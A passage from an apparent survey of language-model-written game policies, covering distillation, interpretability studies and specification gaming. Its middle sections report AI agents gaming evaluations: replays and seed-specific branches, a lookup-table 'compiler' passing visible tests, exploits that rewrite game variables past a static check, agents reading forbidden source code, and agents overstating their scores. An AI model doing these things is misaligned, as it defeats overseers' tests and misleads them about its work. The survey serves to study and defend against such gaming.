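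A much larger study used newer models, but its targets were programs that language models had written. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs from their matches. In each of five rounds, a model saw 20 matches and could write opponents to provoke revealing behavior. The score, 1 − D / D₀, is the share of the initial gap in behavior that the model closed. D is the average difference between the reconstruction's actions and the target's in unseen matches, and D₀ is the same figure for a simple starter program. In poker, for example, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small difference, and folding counts as a large one.

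GPT-5 closed the most of the gap, at 72 percent, and GPT-oss-120b closed the least, at 34 percent. In the game BattleSnake, GPT-5 first guessed that its target moves toward food. When the target moved up where this rule predicted a move left, GPT-5 looked at a state where both moves brought the food closer. It concluded that the target rules out unsafe moves, moves toward the nearest food and prefers vertical moves in a tie.

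The reported scores use each model's best round, which inflates them slightly. A bigger limitation is that every target had at most 443 lines of code, so an exact and fairly short answer existed, whereas a trained network may have no short equivalent.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone* (2026), a language model wrote formulas to imitate 32 medical prediction models. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, but the formulas still fit them well, with an average R² of 0.923, where 1 is perfect. The formulas for all the models had a median of 128 terms, which is a lot to read. An agent is also harder to imitate than a medical prediction model, because one wrong action changes the states that follow.

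A language model can copy a network exactly into code when the network's weights already encode a program. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model wrote the weights of a Breakout network directly, without training. Two coding agents then each translated the weights into Python without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 test states. The agents also reproduced the flaws of networks that played badly, as an explanation of those networks must. But these weights were sparse and encoded an explicit plan, whereas the information in a trained network is usually spread across many weights.

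Code meant to replace a neural agent only has to match the agent's return, and it may not be readable. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, had Codex with GPT-6 Astra write policies from recorded play and the environment's source code. One set of recordings came from a partly trained neural agent controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Codex used ten recorded runs to build a policy that scored 41.0, while the recordings averaged 40.9. The policy is a kernel regression, which calculates each action from how closely the current state resembles stored examples. The code can be short, but the stored numbers determine most of the behavior.

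### Where the program departs from the agent

Rare states are easy to miss when sampling an agent's behavior. If an agent meets a certain danger once in 1,000 steps, a random sample of 500 steps has about a 61 percent chance of missing it. A program that always handles that danger wrongly can still agree with the agent 99.9 percent of the time. Garrido-Merchán avoided the problem on the smaller task by querying the agent in every reachable state, which is impossible in most games.

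The alternative is to choose informative states, and models can be bad at this. In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford course project, Tey and Jiang trained small language models to write programs that imitate hidden functions. The programs were right on 91 percent of test cases when the researchers supplied the examples, but on only 61 percent when the model chose its own. The two experiments used different models, so the choice of examples may not explain the whole difference.

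Several features can also fit the same record equally well. In a key-and-door game on an 8×8 grid, Garrido-Merchán distilled an agent into rules about objects and into decision trees that used cell coordinates. Both worked on that grid, but on a 16×16 grid the rules scored 0.988 and the trees scored zero. Play on the small grid alone would not reveal which features the agent itself used. A language model will probably prefer the feature that makes the most sense to a programmer, even if the network ignores it. Anyone with access to the network can check whether it uses that feature by changing only that feature.

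A language model can also draw on general knowledge of good play and write a program that departs from the recorded actions. In one of Zhang, Cui and colleagues' tasks, the score depends on keeping a ball near a goal, so the ball should brake when it starts to drift away. The recorded actions opposed the ball's motion in only 28.64 percent of such states, but the program's did so in 99.87 percent. The program's braking decisions can therefore match the recorded ones in at most 29 percent of these states. The program played much better than the other methods trained on the same data, but it would be a poor description of whatever produced the recordings. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the same system succeeded every time without any recordings, so its success there is not evidence about how the recorded player worked.

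Tey and Jiang found a smaller error of the same sort. Their model recovered the structure of a function that assigns school grades, but put the boundary between A and B at 90 instead of 93. The model probably picked up the familiar boundary of 90 in training.

Prior knowledge often helps a language model predict facts about the world. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, have a model write one classification rule at a time, giving more weight to labeled examples that the existing rules don't explain. When they replaced the names in the data with arbitrary identifiers, as Sadmine and colleagues had done in MicroRTS, errors tended to rise. The same substitution could show how much the language model relied on the names of the inputs when writing a distilled policy. A stricter check would use two neural agents with equal returns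 but different habits, such as one that moves right first and one that moves up first. A program that explains one of them should match it better than it matches the other.

Keeping several programs also helps, because it shows how much about the agent remains uncertain from its recorded actions. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ROTE, which has a language model write many Python programs and weights each by how well it predicts the observed actions. With five possible actions and a 10 percent allowance for error, a program gives a probability of 0.9 to the action it predicts and 0.025 to each of the others. Each wrong prediction therefore cuts a program's weight by a factor of 36 relative to a program that predicted correctly. ROTE predicted actions up to 50 percent more accurately than competing methods, but it was tested on handwritten programs,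 language-model agents and people.

### Policy trees and prose summaries

Distillation can also start from a language model's own reasoning. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, some agents query a language model before each action, which is slow. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes Co-π-tree, a system in which the model instead writes two trees of if-tests, one to predict the partner's behavior and one to choose the agent's action. After a trial game, the model looks for the branch that caused problems and revises it. Co-π-tree keeps the new version if it scores at least as well as the old one.

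Co-π-tree cut decision time by 97.1 percent and language model queries by 77.7 percent compared with the average of two methods that query a model during play. Its average reward was 35.4 percent above the average of all eight baselines, but only about 6 percent above the strongest one. These results support using the tree in place of the language model during play, but they don't show that it makes the choices the model would have made step by step.

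*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, which describes a trained agent in prose rather than code. Software turns the agent's observations and actions into captions, and GPT-4 Turbo uses them to summarize its strategy. Since no one can run a summary and count how many actions match the agent's, Admoni and colleagues compared the summaries with experts' descriptions. On average, the summaries covered 84 percent of the experts' points, and experts supported 84 percent of the summaries' claims. Every expert rejected the claim that an agent frequently checks for walls. In a study with 192 participants, 75.5 percent preferred the summaries to highlight videos, but the summaries did not make participants significantly better at picking out the right agent from three clips.

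## Hardcoding and specification gaming in generated policies

A program can earn a high return without being good at its game. Take an invented game in which a character crosses a busy road and earns 10 points each time it enters the top row. The traffic depends on a random seed, a number that fixes every random event in the game, so the same seed always produces the same cars. Each of these programs could score well:

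```
replay:
    return stored_moves[step]

seed-specific branch:
    if first_car_x == 37: wait 12 steps, then cross
    else: cross when the gap is wide

scoring flaw:
    if in top row: step down
    else: cross when the gap is wide
```

The replay works only in the traffic that produced it, and the branch helps only when the first car starts at 37. Both are examples of hardcoding, which means writing facts or moves into a program that work only for one particular test. The last program works on any seed, but it collects points by stepping in and out of the top row. This is specification gaming, which means exploiting how the score is calculated to score well without doing the intended task. Neural agents can do this too. Gumin and colleagues' PPO network arguably did in Chase, where it repeatedly bumped into its target.

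### Why a search keeps such programs

A search compares programs by their measured scores, and each score is a sum:

measured score = skill that carries over to new games + fit to the tested seeds + points from scoring flaws

A search that ranks programs by average score doesn't separate code that helps only on particular seeds from code that helps on all of them. Suppose a program scores 70 on each of five seeds. A branch that raises one of those scores to 100 lifts the average to 76, while a real improvement of 3 points on every seed lifts it only to 73. The search therefore selects the branch, which adds nothing on new seeds, and this can happen without any intent to cheat.

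Gumin and colleagues score each program by its worst level. In this example, that removes the reward, because the lowest of the five results is still 70. But a search can patch the worst levels one at a time.

### Four hundred points from a replay

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must get past ladders, ropes and a moving skull to reach a key. An early search by Codex cut the remaining distance to the key from 72 to 28 but never scored a point. *Learning Beyond Gradients* reports that one unattended run in a later 57-game batch scored 400. The program from that run is a list of 86 macro-actions (short bursts of input) that takes 1,769 steps on seed 10001 and hardly responds to the screen.

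Weng says the replay is not a general policy for the game, and argues that ordinary if-statements are badly suited to a long route in which every action depends on timing. The replay does not seem to have broken the batch's main rules, which banned neural networks, reading the game's source code and using hidden state. The agent also had to simplify each new best program and check that the score had not fallen, but a replay passes that check on its own seed.

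The replay worked because the batch ran without sticky actions, a setting that makes the game sometimes ignore the new input and repeat the previous one. With the setting off, the same seed and inputs produce the same game every time, so a list of moves that worked once will work again.

Suppose the chance of a repeat is 25 percent, a common setting, and each macro-action uses a different input from the previous one. The list then contains 85 changes of input, and the chance that all of them take effect on time is 0.75⁸⁵, or about 1 in 40 billion. On average, the game would apply the wrong input on about 28 of the 1,769 steps. Some of these errors would be harmless, such as starting to climb a ladder one step late, but a late jump over the skull could end the run.

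A policy that uses the screen can recover from a late input. If a Pong paddle starts moving one step late, the next image shows the remaining distance to the ball and the program keeps moving the paddle. So sticky actions are a simple test for replays, although they don't reveal scoring flaws and may not reveal branches written for particular seeds. The whole Atari batch ran without sticky actions, so its scores don't show which other programs would fail this test.

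### Shortcuts removed from VizDoom programs

In one simple task in VizDoom, a first-person shooter used to test agents, the agent has to pick up a medical kit at the right moment. *Learning Beyond Gradients* reports that Codex first wrote a policy with access to information about objects, to find out how high the score could go. That policy averaged about 1.01 over ten seeds. A version limited to screen pixels and the player's health averaged 0.94, with a worst result of 0.29, so the extra information raised the average only slightly.

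In a harder task, the player fights monsters while collecting supplies. Early versions of the program tried using the map, object information and branches for particular seeds, but Codex later removed all three. The final program finds monsters, supplies and doorways by color and brightness, and otherwise reads only public values such as health and ammunition. It averaged 557 over ten seeds, with results from 440 to 715.

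Weng gives no scores for the versions with shortcuts, so how removing them affected performance is unknown. During development, Codex ran ten seeds at a time and inspected the failures. If the final ten seeds were the same, the constants could still be tuned to them.

### Rules for a valid controller

Garnier and colleagues set rules before the search began. The right-hand column gives an example of what each rule prevents in a fluid simulator.

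| Rule for the controller | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use only public observations, rewards and permitted actions | Steering by flow values that the sensors don't provide |
| Act only through the official control interface | Pushing an actuator past its limit |
| Never read or change hidden simulator state | Resetting the flow to a calm state |
| Never train or load an opaque learned policy | Hiding a neural network inside an apparently readable program |
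| Leave the reward, episode length and dynamics unchanged | Raising the score by making the test easier |

The controller's memory must follow the same rules, so it can store past sensor readings but no hidden or future values. Before each evaluation, a filter checks the candidate's source code and its use of the interface. A controller that fails goes into the search log as invalid and receives no score, so it can't become the best program. The agent reads this log before it proposes new controllers. Garnier and colleagues don't report how many controllers the filter rejected, so it's unclear how often the agent broke the rules.

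The rules restrict what a controller can use and change, but they don't require it to respond to the flow. The fluid-mixing program alternates between two actions on a fixed schedule, so it is a stored sequence like the Montezuma replay, though far simpler. This is a reasonable solution if the fluid always starts in about the same state, but it is hardcoding if the starting state varies in actual use.

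Written instructions alone don't reliably stop agents from reading a game's source code. Huang and Xiao found that the agent had done so in 30 of 292 trials of their dungeon game, although its instructions discouraged this. These agents had no statistically significant advantage on the hidden levels.

A stronger approach is to build the limits into the game's interface. In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent adapt 568 web games, each with one interface for policies and another for scoring. A policy can read only what a person could see or infer from the screen, so it cannot read face-down cards. A script also checks each game for obvious errors and shortcuts, and a program must succeed at a task at least twice to be credited with completing it. This makes a lucky win less likely to count, but a program that replays recorded moves can still pass if both episodes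 use the same seed.

The scoring can also be wrong. Two other agents, one writing programs and one playing from screenshots, report faults such as a success signal that comes too early. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt 20 games to measure the effect of these reports, which raised the share of correctly implemented tasks from 65 to 72 percent. More than a quarter of the tasks were still faulty, though a program can't exploit every fault.

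### Policies that change the game

Some policies run with direct access to the game's internal variables. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write such policies for two social dilemmas, games in which selfish play hurts the group. In Cleanup, one of the two, ten players collect apples, which grow back only if someone gives up reward to clean a polluted river. All ten run the same program.

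After each round, the model received either the average reward alone or that reward plus four measures of group behavior, including equality and sustainability. In Cleanup, the fuller feedback raised the group's reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75 with Gemini and from 1.14 to 1.37 with Claude. Gallego explains that cleaning too little and cleaning too much can earn the same reward but need opposite corrections, and that the extra measures show which problem the group has.

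Gallego found no evidence of gaming in these runs, but the setup allowed it, because a policy could write to the game's variables as well as read them. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 for exploits, it produced five. Some changed the players' state and others changed how the game world behaves. All five passed a static check, which inspects code without running it and in this case blocks operations such as opening files. They also passed a 50-step trial run.

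The strongest exploits raised one player's reward to 59 times its normal level. One of them also gave the group a higher reward per step, 5.99, than any policy without an exploit, so the additional measures would have made the exploit look like excellent cooperation. This is evidence that a model can find such exploits on request, but weak evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. Gallego mentions several defenses, such as giving the policy a read-only view of the game or running it in a separate process.

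In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 redesign the prompts, feedback and helper functions for the model that writes the policies. To prevent gaming, Gallego did not let Claude edit the validation code. Gallego scored each design on held-out seeds, which were not used in writing the policies. But the system kept any design that beat the previous best on those seeds, however slightly, so the search gradually favored designs that suited those particular seeds. The final scores are probably somewhat too high unless a further set of seeds confirms them.

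### How far visible tests overstate success

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured a similar problem in May 2026 on 30 software tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. None of the tasks involves writing a game policy, so the results apply to game programs only by analogy. Agents could run a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The held-out tests combined the same features in ways the written specification already required. The measure is

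gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One database program, for instance, passed every visible test and 35 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points.

The researchers combined three agents with three search strategies. AIDE branches from the highest-scoring version so far, Linear improves one version step by step, and Autoresearch does the same but keeps the best version found. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a gap of 43 to 48 points with every strategy. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, did best on held-out tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode, which ran several other models, had its largest gap with AIDE. No strategy had the smallest gap for every agent, and longer searches did not reliably close the gap.

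In one AIDE run, Codex first wrote a real C compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. Another version had no compiler and instead looked up the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. AIDE selected this worse version, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed when combined, which is closer to poor engineering than to cheating. Zhao and colleagues call their measure a reward hacking gap, but it includes both kinds of failure. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

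The 90th-percentile gap across runs also grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Most game policies in this field are far below 10,000 lines, where the worst-case gap was 21 points. Their gaps may be smaller still, because new seeds of the same game are usually an easier test than new combinations of features.

### What a reader can catch

People who favor code policies often argue that cheating is easy to see in source code. The table compares what someone would find by reading the code with what an automatic check or a further test could add.

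| Fault | What the code looks like | Automatic check | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A long list of moves and a step counter | Flag actions that don't depend on observations | Sticky actions or new seeds |
| Branch for one seed | A comparison with a seed number or an exact starting position | Finds seed numbers, may miss positions | New seeds |
| Writing to the game's variables | An assignment to a variable the policy should only read | Possible, but Gallego's check missed it | A read-only view of the game |
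| Constants tuned to the tested seeds | Ordinary numbers | None | New seeds |
| Scoring flaw reached through legal moves | An ordinary strategy | None | Watching the play with the intended task in mind |

The argument holds for the first three faults if someone reads the code, but it is much weaker for the last two. In Garnier and colleagues' falling-film controller, the wave's slope has a weight of −0.5847514. An engineer can explain why the slope matters, but can't tell from the code whether that number suits falling films in general or only the starting conditions used in the search.

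Some legitimate code also looks suspicious. Codex's Breakout program changes its behavior at a score of 432, much as the road-crossing program has a special case for a car at position 37. The Breakout rule is sound because the first wall of bricks is worth 432 points in every game, whereas the car's position depends on the seed. A reader has to know the game to tell the two cases apart. The program that exploits the road-crossing score is two lines long and easy to read, but a reader who doesn't know the scoring rule might not see the problem.

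Readable code helps expose gaming only if someone reads it. Anyone who read the lookup-table compiler's code would have seen that it compiled nothing, but AIDE compared only test scores. An earlier version of Zhao and colleagues' study, which they reprint, tested whether having a model review its own search would reduce gaming. They counted a program as gaming when its visible score improved but its performance on a more realistic test did not. Asking the model to look for gaming after each significant gain cut the rate from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on GPU code, but the rate rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on a second set of programming problems.

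### New seeds, changed games and simpler code

Held-out seeds are the most direct test for hardcoding, and they can also show how much of an apparent gain comes from selection. Huang and Xiao checked whether the agents in their dungeon game had written a better program earlier than the one they submitted. When they used the same hidden levels to pick the best version and to score it, that version appeared to beat the submitted one by a median of 0.05 on their scale. When they picked it on half the levels and scored it on the other half, the gain shrank to 0.01, so most of the apparent improvement had come from using the same levels to pick and score.

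In the same study, the agents measured 527 of their policies during development, and these scores were not consistently higher than the scores on hidden levels. This gives some reason not to assume that all programs are overfitted. The scores the agents claimed in writing at the end were less reliable, exceeding the hidden score in 18 of 21 cases.

Changing the game can reveal that a program depends on particular conditions, even if it handles new seeds well. GPT-6 Astra's best StarCraft II controller, developed against Insane, the strongest built-in opponent, won 59 of 60 games across ten difficulty levels. The controllers it developed against the weaker Elite opponent won at most one of six games against Insane. Its Civilization controllers won every game under the conditions they were built for and 74 percent of decided games under seven other sets of conditions. Such a drop doesn't prove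 cheating, because a legitimate controller can also be too specialized, as Garnier and colleagues' cylinder controller was when they moved it to a faster flow.

*Learning Beyond Gradients* recommends forced simplification as another guard against overfitting. Like the removal tests that Garnier and colleagues ran, it removes code that does nothing, but neither study compares results with and without the step. The agent can delete a seed-specific branch if it checks the shorter program on new seeds, where the branch doesn't raise the score. If it checks on the original seeds, the deletion lowers the score, so the agent will put the branch back.

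## Can people read and edit these programs?

Readers can catch a lookup table or a hidden seed number only if they can follow the program, and papers on code policies usually assume that they can. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, report that earlier papers typically printed a few programs and called them interpretable, and that nobody had tested the claim systematically. They also point out that a program is not necessarily interpretable, because one can write a neural network as a program too, in a language whose instructions add layers and nodes.

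Later papers mostly follow the same pattern. Guo and colleagues planned to measure cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, but reported little more than line counts. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) call their factory-scheduling programs readable and editable, and support this by having ChatGPT-4.1 explain one of them.

Studies with people are rare and small. Trivedi and colleagues had three people edit Karel programs. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) had 19 people rate policies for Pong. None of the other code policies described so far appears to have been tested this way. The SySLLM study had 192 participants, but they judged prose summaries rather than code.

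### Rebuilding a program from its description

A study with people needs participants who know both programming and the game, so Bashir and colleagues built an automatic substitute called LINT. It uses a language model, GPT-4 in their experiments, in three separate roles:

1. The explainer reads a program and the rules of its language, then describes the program in plain English. It may give numbers, but it may not go line by line or use programming jargon.
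2. The verifier checks the description for jargon and requests a new one if it finds any.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and the rules of the language, and tries to write the program again. It makes five attempts, and the best one counts.

The score for a set of n programs is

LINT = [B(π₁, π₁′) + … + B(πₙ, πₙ′)] / n

where π′ is the rebuilt version of program π, and B measures how similarly the two behave, from 0 to 1. For a game, B can be the share of states in which both choose the same action. The ban on line-by-line descriptions matters because the explainer could otherwise dictate every weight of a neural network and earn a perfect score for an unreadable policy.

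Bashir and colleagues first tested ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting, and ten deliberately confusing ones for the same tasks, all winners of an obfuscated-code contest. The ordinary programs all scored 1 and the confusing ones 0. They then took 20 MicroRTS programs from an automatic search and padded them with lines that had no effect on play.

| Program compared with the original | Same action | Same match result |
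|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the original | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt after adding 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 |
| Rebuilt after adding 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 |
| Another program from the same search, picked at random | 0.733 | 0.615 |

The score falls as useless lines are added, as it should. With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt program was no closer to the original than a randomly chosen program was, so GPT-4's description no longer helped to rebuild it. Policies that people had written in Java were affected less, and their rebuilt versions still matched 85 percent of actions with 71 useless lines.

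This validation reasonably assumes that padding makes a program harder to understand, but it covers only one kind of difficulty. A person can skip a line they recognize as useless, but skipping doesn't help them understand an odd constant. The bigger weakness is that LINT measures what GPT-4 understands. Bashir and colleagues note that a model may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner, so a beginner could be lost in a program with a high score. A model may also do badly with an unfamiliar language that people could learn in an hour. They advise against using LINT as a target for a search, because the explainer might stop following the rules on descriptions. Another risk is that if a language model wrote the policy, a similar model may follow that model's coding habits more easily than a person would.

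### Counting bytes and microseconds

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* does not use language models. It measures the time a policy takes to compute one action, as a proxy for the effort a person would need to work out that action, and the policy's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

Applying these measurements directly to the policies would mostly compare the software used to run them. The line `policy.predict(s)` is equally short whether the policy has ten numbers or ten thousand, and a neural network can use fast array routines that a decision tree can't. The study therefore "unfolds" every policy into plain Python that carries out each multiplication and comparison separately. In MountainCar, a game about getting a weak car up a hill, an unfolded linear policy computes three weighted sums of position and velocity,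 then compares them to find the largest. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements whatever their size. This contradicts user studies in which people found some decision trees harder than others.

The study distilled neural agents into about 40,000 simpler policies of four types: linear formulas, decision trees, trees that test weighted sums, and small neural networks. Trees computed actions faster than networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type had the best balance of simplicity and reward in every environment, with a small network doing best in LunarLander and a tree in Pong.

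In LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without scoring lower, and in Pong only fairly simple policies solved the game. None of the simplified policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs. Across all the games, the number of inputs was the best predictor of time and size, so choosing good inputs may improve readability more than choosing between a tree and a formula.

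Neither measurement accounts for meaning. Renaming `s[1]` to `velocity` helps a reader but makes the program larger. The method also has trouble with loops whose length depends on the state, which language models often write, because the unfolded program would change size from step to step. Research on ordinary software gives another reason to be cautious about such measurements. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (Simões and Venson, 2025) describes an earlier study of 121 measures of code, documentation and developers. Each measure correlated only weakly with how well people felt they understood the code.

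### What people did with the programs

*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) lists four ways to test whether people understand code: ask them questions about it, ask for their opinions, have them rate their confidence, or have them change it. Researchers studying code policies have used two of these, asking people for their opinions and having them change the code.

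INTERPRETER, a method by Kohler and colleagues, copies a neural agent into a decision tree and prints the tree as Python if-statements. Each test looks at one input or at the difference between two, such as how far the player has moved since the previous frame. Without these differences, even large trees could not match the neural agents on Atari. With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's trees matched or beat the neural agents in six of eight Atari games, but they failed to control two of the simulated walking robots.

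The 19 raters, all machine learning practitioners, compared its Pong program with policies from three other methods. They rated it highest for showing which inputs matter, how the policy uses them, and whether it acts for the right reasons. This is evidence that the program looks readable to experts, but the raters did not have to predict what it would do, and Kohler and colleagues call the study limited. A prediction task would come closer to testing simulatability. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) used one in an online study, in which people watched a simulated car on a highway and predicted its behavior.

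To test editing, Trivedi and colleagues chose a mediocre LEAPS program for each of three Karel tasks and let non-experts with a basic understanding of programming change up to three statements, then up to five.

| Task | Original return | Up to 3 edits | Up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

These gains are large, and nobody could get them by changing three weights of a neural network by hand. But the editing screen played an animation of the current program and updated its return after every change, so the participants may have relied partly on trial and error. Hill climbing with the same number of attempts could be a useful control. If it improved the programs less, the difference would suggest how much the participants gained from understanding the code.

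### Finding mistakes in model-written code

Experiments on ordinary software have had more participants. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers each write two short Java methods, one alone and one with Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model. For a third method, they only read a description of the task. The researchers then planted four errors in each method a participant had produced and five in the unfamiliar one, and asked the participants to find them without running the code.

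| Code | Errors found | Adjusted time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it themselves | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced it with the model | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Had never seen it | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

A policy from an automatic search is most like the unfamiliar code, since no person wrote it or followed its development. The participants missed a third of the errors in that code, even though it was a single method for an everyday task, such as computing a grade, and the task description was next to it. About 13 percent of their markings there were on correct code, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the other two. A reviewer of a 1,000-line strategy would probably miss more errors, unless they could run it and watch it play.

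Users seem to learn less about the result when a model does more of the work. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Students who used a coding agent did much worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. In interviews that Oertel and colleagues conducted themselves, ten participants admitted to checking the model's code only superficially.

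Successful edits don't necessarily show that people understand a program. Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, gave programmers tasks in an existing code base. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, improved their performance but had no detectable effect on how well they understood the code. After writing code, participants with better understanding went back to inspect it 4.7 times as often as the others. The Karel experiment measured only the return of the edited programs, so it doesn't show how well people understood them.

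Code written with AI help is not necessarily harder to change. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomized trial, developers extended other people's programs by hand, with no clear difference in speed between programs written with and without an AI assistant. However, people had worked on all of those programs, which is not true of most evolved policies. The trial also doesn't cover years of maintenance, which *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes as still poorly understood.

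### From short templates to long Python

No experiment has compared the main styles of code policy with human readers. The table is therefore a judgment based on the programs themselves.

| Style | Example | What helps a reader | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten template with fitted numbers | Verma and colleagues' racing programs | Few inputs and a standard form | Knowledge of PID control is necessary |
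| Small language with exhaustive search | Gumin and colleagues' programs of 10 to 30 parts | The whole policy fits in a few lines | Unusual formulas |
| Tree copied from a network | INTERPRETER's programs | Each action depends on only one path through the tree | Many similar tests without a stated purpose |
| Long Python written by a model | Li and colleagues' capture-the-flag strategies | Functions and meaningful names | 500 to 1,700 lines of interacting rules |
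| Python with a planner or memory | Weng's walking robot | The overall method is well known | An action depends on hundreds of simulated steps |

A short program can still be hard to interpret. One scheduling program by Hu, Zhang and Baier has only two conditions. It chooses which job a machine should take next, using five measures of the factory's state, which the program calls LD, AM, AO, JD and ST:

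```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD - 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO - 0.84 JD - 1.84 ST > 0:
    take the job with the most work left
else if -1.11 - 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO - 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:
    take the job with the fewest operations left
else:
    take the job with the shortest next operation
```

If all five measures are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, so the machine takes the job with the most work left. If ST, which describes how evenly the shortest remaining operations are balanced, then rises to 0.7, the first sum drops to −0.133 and the second comes to 0.307, so the machine takes the job with the fewest operations left. Anyone with a calculator can follow these steps, so the program is simulatable. Explaining why a factory should switch rules at that point is much harder. User studies of other kinds of models fit this impression, since people found plain decision trees easier to understand than models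 with equations.

Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer after 39, 45 and 80 days. The resulting program gives exactly the same doses, but uses tests such as "nitrogen minus days since planting is below −39.5". An agronomist confirmed that the program relies on sensible inputs, but most readers would need a while to work out the three dates, which are all they need to know.

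### An easy edit and a treacherous one

In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no points for picking up each one. Neural agents therefore learn to shoot enemies and leave the divers underwater, and INTERPRETER's copy does the same. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

A new rule at the top of the tree sends the agent to the surface when it has a diver. With this rule, the share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. The edit is easy because the top rule takes priority over everything below it, so the editor doesn't have to understand the rest of the tree. But whenever the rule applies, it also switches off all the others, including any that dodge or shoot, and the rescue rate doesn't measure any harm this does to the rest of the agent's play.

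A similar edit to the Pong program did require reading it. One of its six tests used the opponent's height, which tracks the ball's height almost perfectly in normal play, so the program would fail against an opponent that stands still after hitting the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, and the program then played well against both kinds of opponent without retraining. The people who made these edits had designed the method, so the results show what experts can do with such programs but are weaker evidence about other users.

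Edits are riskier when lines affect each other indirectly. One of the MicroRTS programs that Bashir and colleagues print ends with a loop that amounts to this:

```
for each unit:
    train a light fighter (up to 100)
    build a barracks (up to 1)
    harvest (up to 25 units)
    attack the closest enemy
```

In this language, a unit keeps the first order it receives and ignores later ones. Suppose someone swaps the last two lines to make the player more aggressive. Workers can fight as well as harvest, so every worker now gets the order to attack before the harvest line runs, and no new resources come in. Once the initial supply runs out, the unchanged lines that train fighters stop having any effect, and the player soon has no army.

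An edit that looks harmful can also turn out to be harmless. When GPT-4 rebuilt this program from its description, it moved the line that trains workers out of an inner loop, which seemed to lower its priority. Bashir and colleagues found that the program still behaved the same way, because early in a match the player can't yet afford the things that would compete with workers. A reader can't learn this from the code alone, because it doesn't show how a match begins. Running a few matches after every edit is therefore a more reliable check than reading the code.

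### When comments and names mislead

Language models freely add comments to the programs they write, whereas the small languages used in program search have no comments. A model's comments can be wrong. For example, one in Kuang and colleagues' Pong program gets the paddle's direction backward.

Models are generally good at describing finished code. *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) used an automatic classifier to find comments that contradict their code. It flagged 15 percent of human-written comments but at most 4 percent of those from each of six models, and 0.5 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. The classifier makes mistakes, but the gap is large. Many of the human comments were probably correct until someone changed the code.

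Evolved policies face the same danger because they go through dozens or hundreds of revisions. A model may change a threshold without updating the comment above it. *LLMCup* (2025), which studies automatic comment updating, gives examples of updated comments that still describe what the code used to return, and warns that such errors lead to false assumptions and longer debugging. The low error rates for newly written comments may therefore not hold after a hundred revisions.

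Comments also influence how people treat code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-generated solutions to a JavaScript problem, with or without AI-written comments. The comments significantly affected how much of the code the programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise. If fluent comments make people more willing to accept code, incorrect ones can do real damage.

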